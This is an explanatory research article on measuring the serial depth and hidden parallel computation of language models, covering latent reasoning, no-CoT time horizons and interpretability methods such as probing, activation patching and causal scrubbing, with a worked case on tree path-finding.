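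| Latent chain of thought | The last layer's vector becomes the next input, for n steps | About n times as much |
| Persistent memory of vectors | The model reads, processes and rewrites the memory across queries | No fixed limit |

A thousand steps of latent chain of thought give a thousand times the depth of one forward pass. Writing those steps as ordinary text adds no depth, because each path of computation is counted as ending when it reaches a token.

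A recurrent design doesn't always have a long serial path, though. The language model architecture Mamba normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but Sheffield and colleagues note that a mathematically equivalent computation can run in parallel, with overhead that grows only logarithmically with sequence length. The same principle lets a transformer run an automaton by composing functions in pairs. Since depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, Mamba has only moderately more depth than a comparable transformer.

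The two groups disagree about soft tokens, where the model feeds back a weighted mixture of several likely tokens instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as interpretable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model never saw such mixtures in pre-training. Over a thousand soft-token steps, this choice changes the calculated depth by a factor of about a thousand.

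### The statement about Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that part of the model uses looped layers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues quote this sentence, and *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes more of the reply. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later.

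The statement makes a huge number of loops unlikely in the models as OpenAI runs them. But it gives no absolute figure, and the quoted text doesn't explain how OpenAI counts depth or compare Astra with its immediate predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues think those predecessors may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, pointed out that the number of loops might be a setting that OpenAI keeps low for now and could easily raise.

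Total depth matters more for this question than whether the model loops its layers. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reused layers add hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do. Running 32 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 64 layers once.

OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible contributor but say the cause is unclear.

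More loops also don't guarantee more useful steps. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* surveys research on looped models, but a language model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. According to the survey, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) looped a four-layer network up to twelve times and found that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of total depth. It also says Fu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could train with up to twelve.

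### How long a task models can do without writing

Another approach is to stop a model from reasoning in text and test what it can still do. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, describes the main results of their group's paper *Think Fast* (2026), which extends earlier work by Greenblatt. The group tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge and other areas. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before their answers.

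They estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would need to answer each question. Some of these times came from existing data and some from small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. They then fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The model's no-CoT time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question in eight attempts. On this scale, GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. For comparison, they cite a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could write out their reasoning.

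Recall can inflate the estimate. If a person takes five minutes to derive something that a model has memorised, the question counts as five minutes of work even though the model only recalled the answer. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks include factual recall, but argue that many of the questions depend heavily on reasoning, so the horizon is a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. The trend also holds within separate subject areas, where doubling times range from 246 to 387 days, but memorised answers could raise scores in every area. However, the test may understate what a reasoning model can do, because such models are not usually made to answer immediately.

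*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies 37 of the benchmarks to Astra. The model scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard questions to locate the 50% point. A direct fit to the short-answer questions gives 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, on which Astra is assumed to score zero, reduces this to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that no longer separate easy from hard questions gives 9.2 minutes. The post's final estimate is "probably around 15-40 mins", but this depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks. When a commenter asked for evidence for the zero scores, the reply cited Astra's low scores on shorter tasks such as sudoku.

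The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on this assumption. GPT-5.5 scored 63% on chains of look-ups and 44% on causal reasoning, while Astra scored 100% on both. On sudoku, Astra scored only 31%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5. The two runs used different prompts and numbers of samples, but that seems unlikely to explain the largest gains. Astra can do more than its predecessor without writing out intermediate steps, but the size of the improvement depends on the kind of multi-step task.

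### Why a longer horizon doesn't show parallel work

Human time measures total work, not serial depth. At five seconds per addition, a person takes three minutes to do 36 separate additions or to keep one running total through 36 additions. A horizon that doubles every year while depth grows by perhaps a fifth therefore does not by itself show that models are learning to work in parallel.

A model could also reach a longer horizon without solving subproblems in parallel. It may have memorised more answers or intermediate facts, which lets it skip steps. It may have learned a shortcut, such as finding a string's parity by counting. Or it may need fewer layers for each step. A 64-layer model that uses four layers for each dependent step can do 16 steps in a row, while one that uses two can do 32.

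Even the small growth in depth could matter. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from the *Think Fast* experiments that open-weight models with 1.3 times as many layers had twice the horizon. According to the post, these experiments had several confounders and the exact number is uncertain. If the estimate holds, a 1.22-fold increase in depth each year would correspond to about three quarters of a doubling in the horizon.

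Astra's perfect score on look-up chains of up to ten hops has the same ambiguity. Pointer doubling can cover ten hops in four rounds. Following the chain one hop at a time takes ten rounds, which would also fit in a few dozen layers if each hop took one or two.

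## Designing a test that separates parallel from serial computation

A model can reach a correct answer through either serial or parallel computation, so a test has to examine the subresults inside the forward pass. The experimenter picks a task with known subresults, finds the layer and position where each one appears, then alters each one separately to see how the answer changes.

### Choosing the task

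The task needs known subresults, with known dependencies between them. To separate serial depth from total work, the experimenter compares two tasks with the same number of operations but different depths. With eight numbers, and ∘ standing for any operation, a balanced tree is

((a∘b)∘(c∘d))∘((e∘f)∘(g∘h))

and a chain is

((((((a∘b)∘c)∘d)∘e)∘f)∘g)∘h

The tree and the chain both have seven operations and six pairs of brackets, but the tree has a depth of three and the chain a depth of seven. If a model that has to answer immediately does much better on trees, the number of operations can't be the reason. The size of the numbers could be, so the intermediate values should be kept in the same range in both tasks by keeping only the last digit after each step. Token counts are also worth checking, because tokenisers often merge neighbouring brackets.

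Kurtulush's results don't control for the total amount of work. Without CoT, Qwen-32B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on problems with seven or more, but problems with more equations also require more work.

The test should mix operations, because a model can add a long sum in pairs however it is bracketed. Mixing makes regrouping harder but doesn't rule it out. For example, (((x×3)+2)×4)+5 equals 12x+13, so a model could combine the later steps before it has the value of x.

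Subtraction is useful because the order of the numbers matters. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that treated every operation as commutative, as if 4−9 were the same as 9−4. These models did well on fixed templates, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

Finally, the subresults should differ from the inputs. The earlier example, (2+3)×(4+5), would be a poor test item because 5 is both the first sum and an operand in the second bracket. (3+4)×(2+6) is better because its sums, 7 and 8, do not appear in the prompt.

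### Reading subresults with probes

To build a linear probe, the experimenter runs the model on thousands of expressions, saves the vector at one position and layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the subresult from that vector. The probe's accuracy on new expressions measures how well a linear readout can recover the subresult. Repeating this at every layer and position shows where each subresult is readable.

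The type of probe matters. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested how well several kinds could predict the number a model was about to write. The probe it calls linear did poorly, while a logistic probe, which learns a separate direction for each possible value, reached about 92%.

A probe can also do the arithmetic itself. Suppose the vector at the first closing bracket contains copies of 3 and 4 but not their sum. Addition is a linear operation, so a linear probe can give both copies the same weight and output 7. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the model had computed the sum.

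Three controls help with this problem. Two of them appear in *Represented Is Not Computed*, in which Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The answer is ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. Linear probes explained 96% of the variance in the intermediate value N/Bᴰ (R² = 0.96).

- **Inputs alone.** A linear model that received only N, B and D reached an R² of 0.50, so the network made the value easier to read.
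- **An untrained network.** Probes could recover some intermediate values from randomly initialised networks nearly as well as from trained ones. Much of the readability therefore didn't come from anything the model had learned.
- **A control task.** The experimenter assigns a random number to each pair of operands and trains the same probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds can fit arbitrary functions of the inputs, so its success on the real sum means little. Hewitt and Liang introduced controls for memorising probes in 2019.

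In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) used a control task to show that high probe accuracy couldn't identify which operation Qwen2.5-7B had performed. Just before the model wrote a subresult, probes could read four random functions of the two operands with 99–100% accuracy, the same as for the real sum and difference.

Merin's solution uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain a plus or a minus sign. After removing the operands' own contributions from the vectors, it measures how much of the remaining variance the sum a+b and the difference a−b each explain. D₊ is the sum's share minus the difference's share on addition prompts, and D₋ is the difference's share minus the sum's share on subtraction prompts. Their average,

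I = (D₊ + D₋)/2

is positive if the vectors follow the operation. A general mixture of the operands that favours the sum on both kinds of prompt raises D₊ but lowers D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out.

A failed probe isn't strong evidence that the information is absent, either. Merin compared word problems that differed in a single digit and found a trace of that digit at the last prompt token in all four models tested. Ordinary probes, which take one prompt at a time, decoded the digit with at most 52% accuracy, even after training on 45,000 questions. On uniform prompts such as bare additions, though, they decoded both operands with 96–100% accuracy.

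### The logit lens and Patchscopes

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate vector:

u(xₗ) = RMSNorm(xₗ)W_U

RMSNorm rescales the vector and W_U is the output matrix, so the result is the token scores the model would give if it stopped at layer l. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied this method to Llama 3.2-3B and found that the intermediate result was the top token at some layer between 16 and 27 for 63.6% of 4,401 arithmetic prompts. It always became the top token just after an MLP added its output.

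For the other 36.4%, the model may not have computed the intermediate result, or it may have stored it in a form that the output matrix can't decode. The top token is also a poor measure of parallel work. If the sums 7 and 8 share a vector at the equals sign, only one of them can rank first, so the experimenter should record the scores of both.

Patchscopes turns a vector into text. The experimenter copies the vector into a second prompt, in place of a placeholder word. That prompt contains a few examples, such as a country followed by a short description of it, so the model describes whatever the copied vector represents.

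At shallow layers this output can be random, and random text often mentions common countries or cities. This is a serious problem when recording the earliest layer at which an entity appears, because a single chance match can determine the result. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reported results after discarding the 90% of outputs least similar to the original question. For four-step questions in Llama 3-8B, this raised the average layer at which the final answer first appeared at the subject's last token from 4.6 to 10.3. Small numbers such as 7 and 8 probably appear by chance too, so an arithmetic test should measure how often they appear when neither is a subresult.

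Attribution graphs, which trace influence between learned features, can suggest further places to look. But none of these readouts shows that the model uses the information found. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country containing a given city. From layer 12 on, a probe at the last token could identify the country, which the question didn't name, with 92–100% accuracy. Replacing the entire vector at that token had no effect on the answer, but replacing only the directions that represent the country, at the token position of the city's name, often changed it.

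### The factorial patching experiment

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a vector. The experimenter saves the vector from a run on one prompt, the donor, and inserts it at the same position and layer during a run on another prompt, the base. The effect is usually measured by the logit difference:

LD(r, r′) = Logit(r) − Logit(r′)

where r and r′ are two possible answers and a logit is the model's score for a token before it becomes a probability. If r is the answer the patch should produce and r′ is the original answer, a successful patch turns LD from negative to positive.

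Take (3+4)×(2+6) as the base, with the answer 56. The donor (5+4)×(2+6) provides a first sum of 9, and the donor (3+4)×(1+4) provides a second sum of 5. The experimenter patches the first closing bracket, then the second, then both. If each bracket contains a finished sum, three explanations of how the model works predict different answers:

| Patch | Parallel sums | Serial chain | Memorised answer |
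|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| First sum becomes 9 | 72 | 72 | 56 |
| Second sum becomes 5 | 35 | 56 | 56 |
| Both | 45 | 72 | 56 |

The serial chain in the table finds 7, multiplies it by 2 to get 14, then adds 7×6. It never uses 8, so changing an 8 that a probe can read has no effect. In the last column, the model looks up the answer directly from the operands, and any sums a probe finds are unused by-products.

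Patching only the first sum can't distinguish the parallel scheme from the serial chain. The double patch is the most informative, because 45 isn't the answer to the base expression or to either donor expression, and a patch that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce it. The patch could still work by chance on a single expression, so the test needs hundreds of expressions.

A chained prompt such as ((3+4)×2)+6 is a useful comparison. Changing the subresult of 3+4 from 7 to 9 should change the next subresult from 14 to 18 and the answer from 20 to 24. Changing the 14 to 10 should make the answer 16, whether or not the experimenter also changes the 7. The later patch overrides the earlier one in a chain, whereas both patches affect the answer in the tree.

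Tokenisation affects how easy this is to measure. Llama3-8B has a single token for each number from 0 to 1,000 (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, 2024), so one logit covers the whole answer. Qwen2.5 models write one digit at a time, but 56, 72, 35 and 45 all start with different digits, so the first digit is enough to tell them apart.

### Checking that the sums are independent

The second closing bracket comes after the first, so its vector could also contain information about the first sum. That's why the donor for the second sum keeps 3+4 unchanged. Otherwise one patch might change both sums.

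The experimenter can test for such a dependence directly by replacing the second bracket's vector with the one from (5+4)×(2+6), where only the first sum is different. If the answer stays at 56, the second bracket's vector carries no information about the first sum that affects the answer. A probe can also check this, since its readout for the second sum should still be 8 after the first sum changes to 9.

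Darade and Thorat tested what information their model passed from the position of D to the output by patching that route with donors that differed in one input at a time. When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the patch never changed the answer. When it differed only in D, the model gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. The route therefore carried only D, even though N/Bᴰ was readable at D's position.

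Further tests showed mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which merged late in the network. Despite looking parallel, this doesn't meet the condition that the model produces at least two distinct subresults, because N, B and D are inputs.

### Telling finished sums from copied operands

A successful patch at a bracket doesn't show that the model had already computed the sum there. The vector at the bracket might contain copies of 5 and 4, which a later layer adds. Patching the whole vector would then still change the answer to 72.

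*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compares donors that change only the operands with donors that also change the intermediate result. In the arithmetic example, a donor could replace 3+4 with 5+2, which keeps the sum at 7. Patching the 3 with the 5 should change the first sum to 9, but patching the closing bracket should leave the answer at 56. This comparison locates where the separate operands stop mattering, but it can't rule out that the bracket contains both operands.

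Using a donor prompt with a different operation gives more information. Suppose the donor's first bracket is (12−3). If the patched vector contains the result, 9, the answer should be 9×8 = 72. If it contains only 12 and 3, and a later layer adds them because the base prompt has a plus sign, the answer should be 15×8 = 120. An answer of 120 would rule out a finished result, but 72 wouldn't quite prove one, since the vector might also contain a copy of the minus sign, which a later layer could use to subtract.

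Merin's method removes the directions that carry a copied operand, then replaces only those that distinguish values of the subresult and compares the effect with that of replacing random directions. Merin used it to retest a claim from *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) about when models compute subresults. When Merin left the copied operand in, the replacement changed the answer in 28–35% of cases, which seemed to show that the model had already computed a subresult. Removing the operand reduced this to 1–3%.

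Removing the copy can also remove part of the real subresult. Merin tried this version on five small models known to use the value, and it detected the value in only three.

### Comparing the layers

The experimenter now repeats the patches at every layer. Before the first layer, a closing bracket has the same vector whatever the operands are, so patching it has no effect. The patch starts to have an effect once information about the operands has reached the bracket, and it stops having one after later positions have read that information.

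If the patches for both sums start to work at layers 4 to 6, the model probably computes the sums in parallel. If the patches for the second sum start to work only at layers 10 to 12, the model probably computes them one after the other. The layers where the patches stop working are less informative, since the residual stream can keep a sum long after the model computes it.

The experimenter can find where the sums form by patching a single MLP's output instead of the whole residual stream. That output contains only what the MLP adds, so the patch leaves anything stored earlier unchanged. If one sum forms later than the other, swapping the brackets to give (2+6)×(3+4) shows whether the delay comes from the particular sum or from its place in the prompt.

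Separating parallel from serial computation requires interventions fine enough to show the order in which partial results form. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* patched blocks of four layers, which can't show the order of two sums that form within the same block. KV-cache transplants, which move the stored keys and values for a whole stretch of text, are even less suitable.

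The model might not compute the sums at the brackets. *All for One* (2025) reports that language models solve mental arithmetic "at the last token", using information from other tokens. In that case, the brackets pass on operands, and the experimenter has to separate the two sums within the vector at the equals sign.

### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually asks whether a change in a subresult changes the answer. Causal scrubbing asks whether changes that shouldn't matter really don't. If the first bracket matters only through its sum, the experimenter should be able to replace its vector with one from any prompt whose first sum is also 7, such as one with (5+2) or (1+6). Brinkmann and colleagues, who used the method on their tree-searching model, calculate the share of performance that survives as

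L_CS = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the normal loss, a measure of prediction error, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same score. If L_model is 0.2, L_scrubbed is 0.6 and L_random is 4.2, the fraction of performance that survives is (0.6 − 4.2)/(0.2 − 4.2) = 0.9, or 90%.

This score means little without a list of what the experimenter swapped, because a hypothesis so vague that it allows no swaps always scores 100%. A high score also doesn't show when the model computed each sum, so it can't distinguish sums computed in parallel from sums computed one after the other.

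### When other components repair the damage

A patch or ablation (disabling a component) can fail to change the answer even though the model normally uses the component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual to the original answer, while late MLPs that normally lowered that answer's score lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score.

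McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect, with everything else held fixed, from its total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. The direct effect can be large while the total effect is small, because later layers can compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of compensation, or self-repair, for individual attention heads in models of various sizes and families, though it was imperfect and varied from prompt to prompt.

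In the factorial experiment, self-repair could restore the answer to 56 after a patch, which would make a model that computes sums look as if it had memorised the answer. Using natural values from other prompts doesn't prevent this, because McGrath and colleagues used them and still saw self-repair. The experimenter can look for later components whose contributions change after the patch and patch those as well.

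Self-repair can also make a model look more parallel than it is. If a second component produces the sum only after the experimenter disables the first, the two don't normally work in parallel. The experimenter can tell by checking whether the second component also produces the sum in an undisturbed run.

### When a patch puts the model into an unnatural state

Patched vectors often fall outside the range a model normally produces, according to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). For example, if two features always rise and fall together, patching only one creates a combination that never occurs naturally. This is harmless if later layers treat the patched vector like an ordinary one, but misleading if the vector triggers behaviour that ordinary ones don't.

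*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which a patch succeeded by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues have disputed how common this is in practice, but the possibility is especially relevant to claims of parallel computation because a patch can produce the predicted answer even if the model doesn't normally take that route.

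*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a practical check for whether an intervention changes the output only by disrupting the model. Its patches and other interventions on a Gemma 3 model kept the cosine similarity to the original vectors above 0.99 and changed their lengths by no more than about 10%, both within the natural variation between prompts. The interventions shifted the vectors at a neighbouring position by a similar amount but affected the output very differently, so general disruption couldn't explain the result.

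In the arithmetic example, we can also compare the double-patched run with an ordinary run on the prompt (5+4)×(1+4), whose sums are 9 and 5. The vectors at the equals sign should be similar in both runs.

### Hypotheses that fit any network

Researchers sometimes use training to find where a subresult is stored instead of choosing a position in advance. In causal abstraction, they train an alignment map that converts a network's vectors into new coordinates and assigns some of these coordinates to each step of a proposed algorithm. They then swap the coordinates' values between inputs and count how often the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

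*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly mild assumptions, including that no layer loses information about the input, such a map can match any network that solves the task to any algorithm that solves it.

One of their experiments used a task with the same structure as the arithmetic example: deciding whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). One proposed algorithm computes both inner comparisons and then combines them, while another computes only the left one and does the rest in a single step. Both algorithms fitted the third layer of a small trained network much worse than the earlier layers when the maps were linear, but fitted every layer almost perfectly when the maps were flexible and nonlinear. The most complex maps even reached over 80% on networks with random weights.

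Some patching is still meaningful despite this result. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their proof relies on extreme overfitting, and it doesn't guarantee that such a map could be learned from limited data or would work on new inputs. Patching a whole vector at a bracket uses no trained map, but trying every layer and position and reporting the best one is also fitting. The experimenter should therefore choose the location on one set of prompts and test it on another.

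Even a fair test can support two descriptions at once. For example, a network that computes both comparisons also passes the test for computing the left one. Evidence that it computes both has to come from cases where an algorithm that computes only one would incorrectly predict the network's behavior.

### A checklist for published claims

A good readout supports the claim that a model represents two subresults. Successful patches support the claim that it uses them, and only evidence about layers can support the claim that it computes them in parallel. A paper that makes the last claim should meet these criteria:

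- The task varies depth at a fixed number of operations, and regrouping or memorising would lead to different predictions.
- The probes do better than the same probes on the inputs alone, on an untrained network and on random labels.
- Each single patch produces the specific answer predicted for it, and so does the double patch.
- Changing either subresult leaves the readout of the other unchanged.
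- The layers in which the subresults form overlap, and the measurements are fine enough to show it.
- Patching random directions or a neighbouring position has little effect, and the patched vectors stay within the natural range.
- The authors looked for backup components before treating a missing effect as evidence.
- They fixed the locations and any learned map before testing on new prompts, and the same procedure fails on a network with random weights.
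- They report the share of prompts on which the predictions hold, including prompts the model gets wrong.

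## A complete worked case: path finding in trees

Brinkmann and colleagues applied probes, patching and causal scrubbing to their small tree-searching model. The model has one attention head per layer, so they could propose a role for every head. Their evidence is strong for the serial part of the algorithm and weaker for the parallel part.

### The task and the model

Each tree has 16 numbered nodes and 15 edges, and each edge leads from a parent to a child. No node has more than two children. The prompt lists the edges, then gives a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf (a node without children). The model must write the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

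In one tree from the paper's appendix, the root is 9 and two branches lead down from it:

- 9→1→5→13→15→0→6→12→10→11
- 9→7→8→14→4→3→2

The goal is 11, so the first node the model should write is 1. Nothing near the root shows that 1 is a better choice than 7. Going up from 11 is easy, because every node has only one parent, but the model has to get almost all the way up before it can write anything.

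*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) repeated the study and showed that accuracy depends heavily on the order in which the model writes the path. A two-layer model without MLPs, trained to write paths from the root to the leaf, reached only 54% accuracy after 50 passes through the training data. The same kind of model, trained to write paths from the leaf to the root, reached 99.7% after two passes. Going from leaf to root, the model can look up each node from the one it just wrote, so it never needs more than one step per forward pass.

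Brinkmann and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to write the path through a tree from the root down. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions, and each MLP has 512 neurons. They trained it on 150,000 trees with the edges in random order. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the complete path correctly 99.7% of the time. By the paper's formula, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, too many for the model to have memorised.

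### Climbing from the goal

The head in layer 1 adds each edge's parent to the edge's second token, which already holds the child, so the token for 11 in the edge 10→11 now carries both numbers. It also copies the goal into the final position, where the model predicts the next node.

The heads in the layers above can then climb the tree. Interpretability researchers already knew of induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B … A. The heads in this model do the reverse, returning A, the parent of B, when given A B … B. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads and call the whole climb backward chaining.

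In the example, the final position holds 11 after layer 1. The head in layer 2 finds the edge whose child is 11 and copies its parent, 10. Layer 3 finds the edge whose child is 10 and copies 12. Layers 4, 5 and 6 copy 6, 0 and 15 in the same way. A model with L layers can climb L − 1 edges this way, so this six-layer model climbs five and stops at 15, still four edges below the root.

The climb also has to stop at the right place. When the root is only four edges above the goal, the head in layer 6 doesn't act as a deduction head. *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso et al., 2023), an earlier project by two of the same researchers, offers an untested guess that the MLPs detect when the climb is finished. The guess was based on the fact that positions that had finished climbing attended to themselves.

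### Evidence for the climb

The first evidence comes from linear probes that Brinkmann and colleagues trained on 8,000 examples and tested on another 8,000. They report F1 scores, which combine the fraction of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the fraction of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1.

| What the probe reads | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole edge, at the parent's token | 0.13 | 0.19 |
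| Whole edge, at the child's token | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Goal, at the path positions | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The scores are low before layer 1, so the probe can't be reading the edge from the token alone. The score at the parent's token stays low because the child comes later in the text and the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens.

Causal scrubbing then tests whether the model climbs the tree one edge per layer. If the hypothesis is right, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the example, the head in layer 3 writes 12, so its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree in which 12 is two edges above the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues made such swaps for every head, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

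This test is demanding because the hypothesis specifies a node for each layer. The test also covers layers the researchers couldn't analyse directly. For layer 2, they could multiply out the weight matrices and see that the head matches the goal to the child's token of an edge. In higher layers, the intervening MLPs made that calculation intractable.

On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still passed the test. But swapping the outputs of the heads in layers 5 and 6 made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so on these paths the two heads must be doing something besides climbing one more level.

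### Climbing from other nodes at the same time

Brinkmann and colleagues found that while the final position climbs from the goal, register tokens climb from other nodes. The model doesn't need the registers' own content. Some are commas, and others are the parent tokens of edges, which are redundant once layer 1 has copied each parent to its child's token. In layer 1, each register picks up a node to start from, and the deduction heads in the next layers climb from there. The last layers copy these partial paths to the final position and join them where they overlap, which the paper calls path merging.

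Suppose the path is n0→n1→n2→n3→n4→n5→n6→n7, where n0 is the root and n7 is the goal. The root has a second child, so the model has to compute which of the two leads to n7. One register happens to start at n4.

| After layer | Final position holds | Register holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n7 | n4 |
| 2 | n7, n6 | n4, n3 |
| 3 | n7, n6, n5 | n4, n3, n2 |
| 4 | n7, n6, n5, n4 | n4, n3, n2, n1 |

In layer 5, the head at the final position copies the register's partial path. Both partial paths contain n4, so together they connect n7 to n1, and the model can write n1. Without the register, the climb from the goal would reach n3 in layer 5 and n2 in layer 6, one node short of n1.

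The model needs this help only at the start of a long path. Each forward pass restarts the climb from the goal, and the remaining distance shrinks with each node the model writes. After it has written n1 and n2, the goal is five edges away and the climb alone is enough.

This scheme meets all three conditions for solving subproblems in parallel. The stretches from n7 to n4 and from n4 to n1 are different parts of the path, and they form during the same four layers before layer 5 joins them. They are also independent, because the registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask keeps all information about the goal out of them. Conversely, the scrubbing results show that the first four heads at the final position write only what the climb from the goal requires.

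### How a register chooses where to start

A register's starting node can't be selected to suit the goal, because the register has to start before the goal appears. Brinkmann and colleagues recorded the starting nodes over 1,000 trees and found that most registers start at one particular node more often than any other. For example, the register at position 36 usually starts at node 6. It starts at another node if 6 appears only later in the prompt or if 6 is a leaf, because a leaf never appears as a parent and so there is no parent token to copy. The preference comes from a match between the register's position and the token for the node's number, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the tree.

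The numbers are assigned to nodes at random, so the starting point is in effect random, and many of these climbs must be useless. They are more likely to be useful on trees with long paths, where the model needs the most help. A path of seven edges includes 8 of the 16 nodes, while a path of twelve edges includes 13.

Each partial path grows by only one edge per layer, unlike in pointer doubling, so four layers give partial paths of three edges. The nine-edge example needs three pieces: 11 to 6, 6 to 13 and 13 to 9. The final position supplies the first, which leaves two for the registers. This fits what Brinkmann and colleagues found for that tree when they blocked the final position from attending to particular registers in the last two layers. They show two registers whose information mattered to the prediction, but they don't say that these held exactly those two pieces.

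### Evidence for the registers

To show that registers contain partial paths, Brinkmann and colleagues trained another probe to recover all the edges of the stored partial path from the register positions after layer 4. The probe reached an F1 score of 92.82%.

This score is less impressive than it looks because the probe's labels came from the attention patterns, so the two aren't independent. The heads put nearly all their attention on one position at a time, which let the researchers read off the nodes a register had copied and use them as labels. The probe is still useful because it confirms that the copied information survives in the vector in a readable form. The paper also gives no score for earlier layers or for an untrained network.

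Patching gives better evidence. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the registers' vectors after layer 4 with vectors from other trees and measured the change in the logit difference. They ran the test ten times with 1,000 samples each, using only nodes with more than one child, where the model has to choose between branches. The patch had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

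The change comes at the distance where the model has no layers left to continue climbing from the goal. This would be hard to explain if the registers were unused by-products, or if the patch simply damaged the model, which should have hurt performance on short paths too.

Still, the patch shows only that the model does worse with the wrong register contents. A stronger experiment would insert a partial path that leads to the root's other child and check whether the model then outputs that child. In the constructed example, the donor register would connect n4 to the wrong child of n0, and the merged path should lead there. The paper doesn't report such a test. So there is good evidence that registers matter on long paths, but less direct evidence that the model joins their partial paths at a shared node.

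The registers also don't fully explain the model's predictions on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues say other factors contribute, including a rule of thumb based on looking one step ahead.

### Looking one step ahead

The rule of thumb favours children of the current node that have children of their own. A leaf that isn't the goal is a dead end, so avoiding leaves improves the model's guesses when it hasn't found the whole path.

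Probes at the final position show this information appearing late:

| What the probe reads | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children of the current node | 0% | 47.88% | 98.20% |
| Which of them are leaves | 0% | 49.71% | 95.76% |

The heads in layers 5 and 6 produce the effect by adding to and subtracting from node scores. They attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, and each edge they attend to raises its parent's score and lowers its child's. Most nodes inside the tree are both a parent and a child, so the two changes roughly cancel. Leaves are only ever children, so their scores fall. The heads skip the edges from the current node to its children, so those children's scores aren't lowered, and any that are parents themselves still have their scores raised. Nodes already on the written path lower their own scores, which keeps the model from going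 back.

This doesn't help in the example with root 9, because both 1 and 7 have children and the model has to determine which one leads to 11. But a path of 15 edges includes every node of the tree, so there are no choices to make. A path of 13 edges leaves out only two nodes, so the model has few chances to go wrong. High accuracy on the longest paths is therefore weak evidence for merging.

Maltoni and Ferrara saw a related pattern during training. After two passes through the data, their model did worst on paths of intermediate length. They think this is because trees with such paths are more balanced and require more choices between two children.

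The rule also affects how to interpret the register patching. The test used nodes with more than one child, but as described it didn't require both children to be parents. Where one child was a leaf, the model could have chosen correctly without any register, so the test may understate the registers' importance for harder choices.

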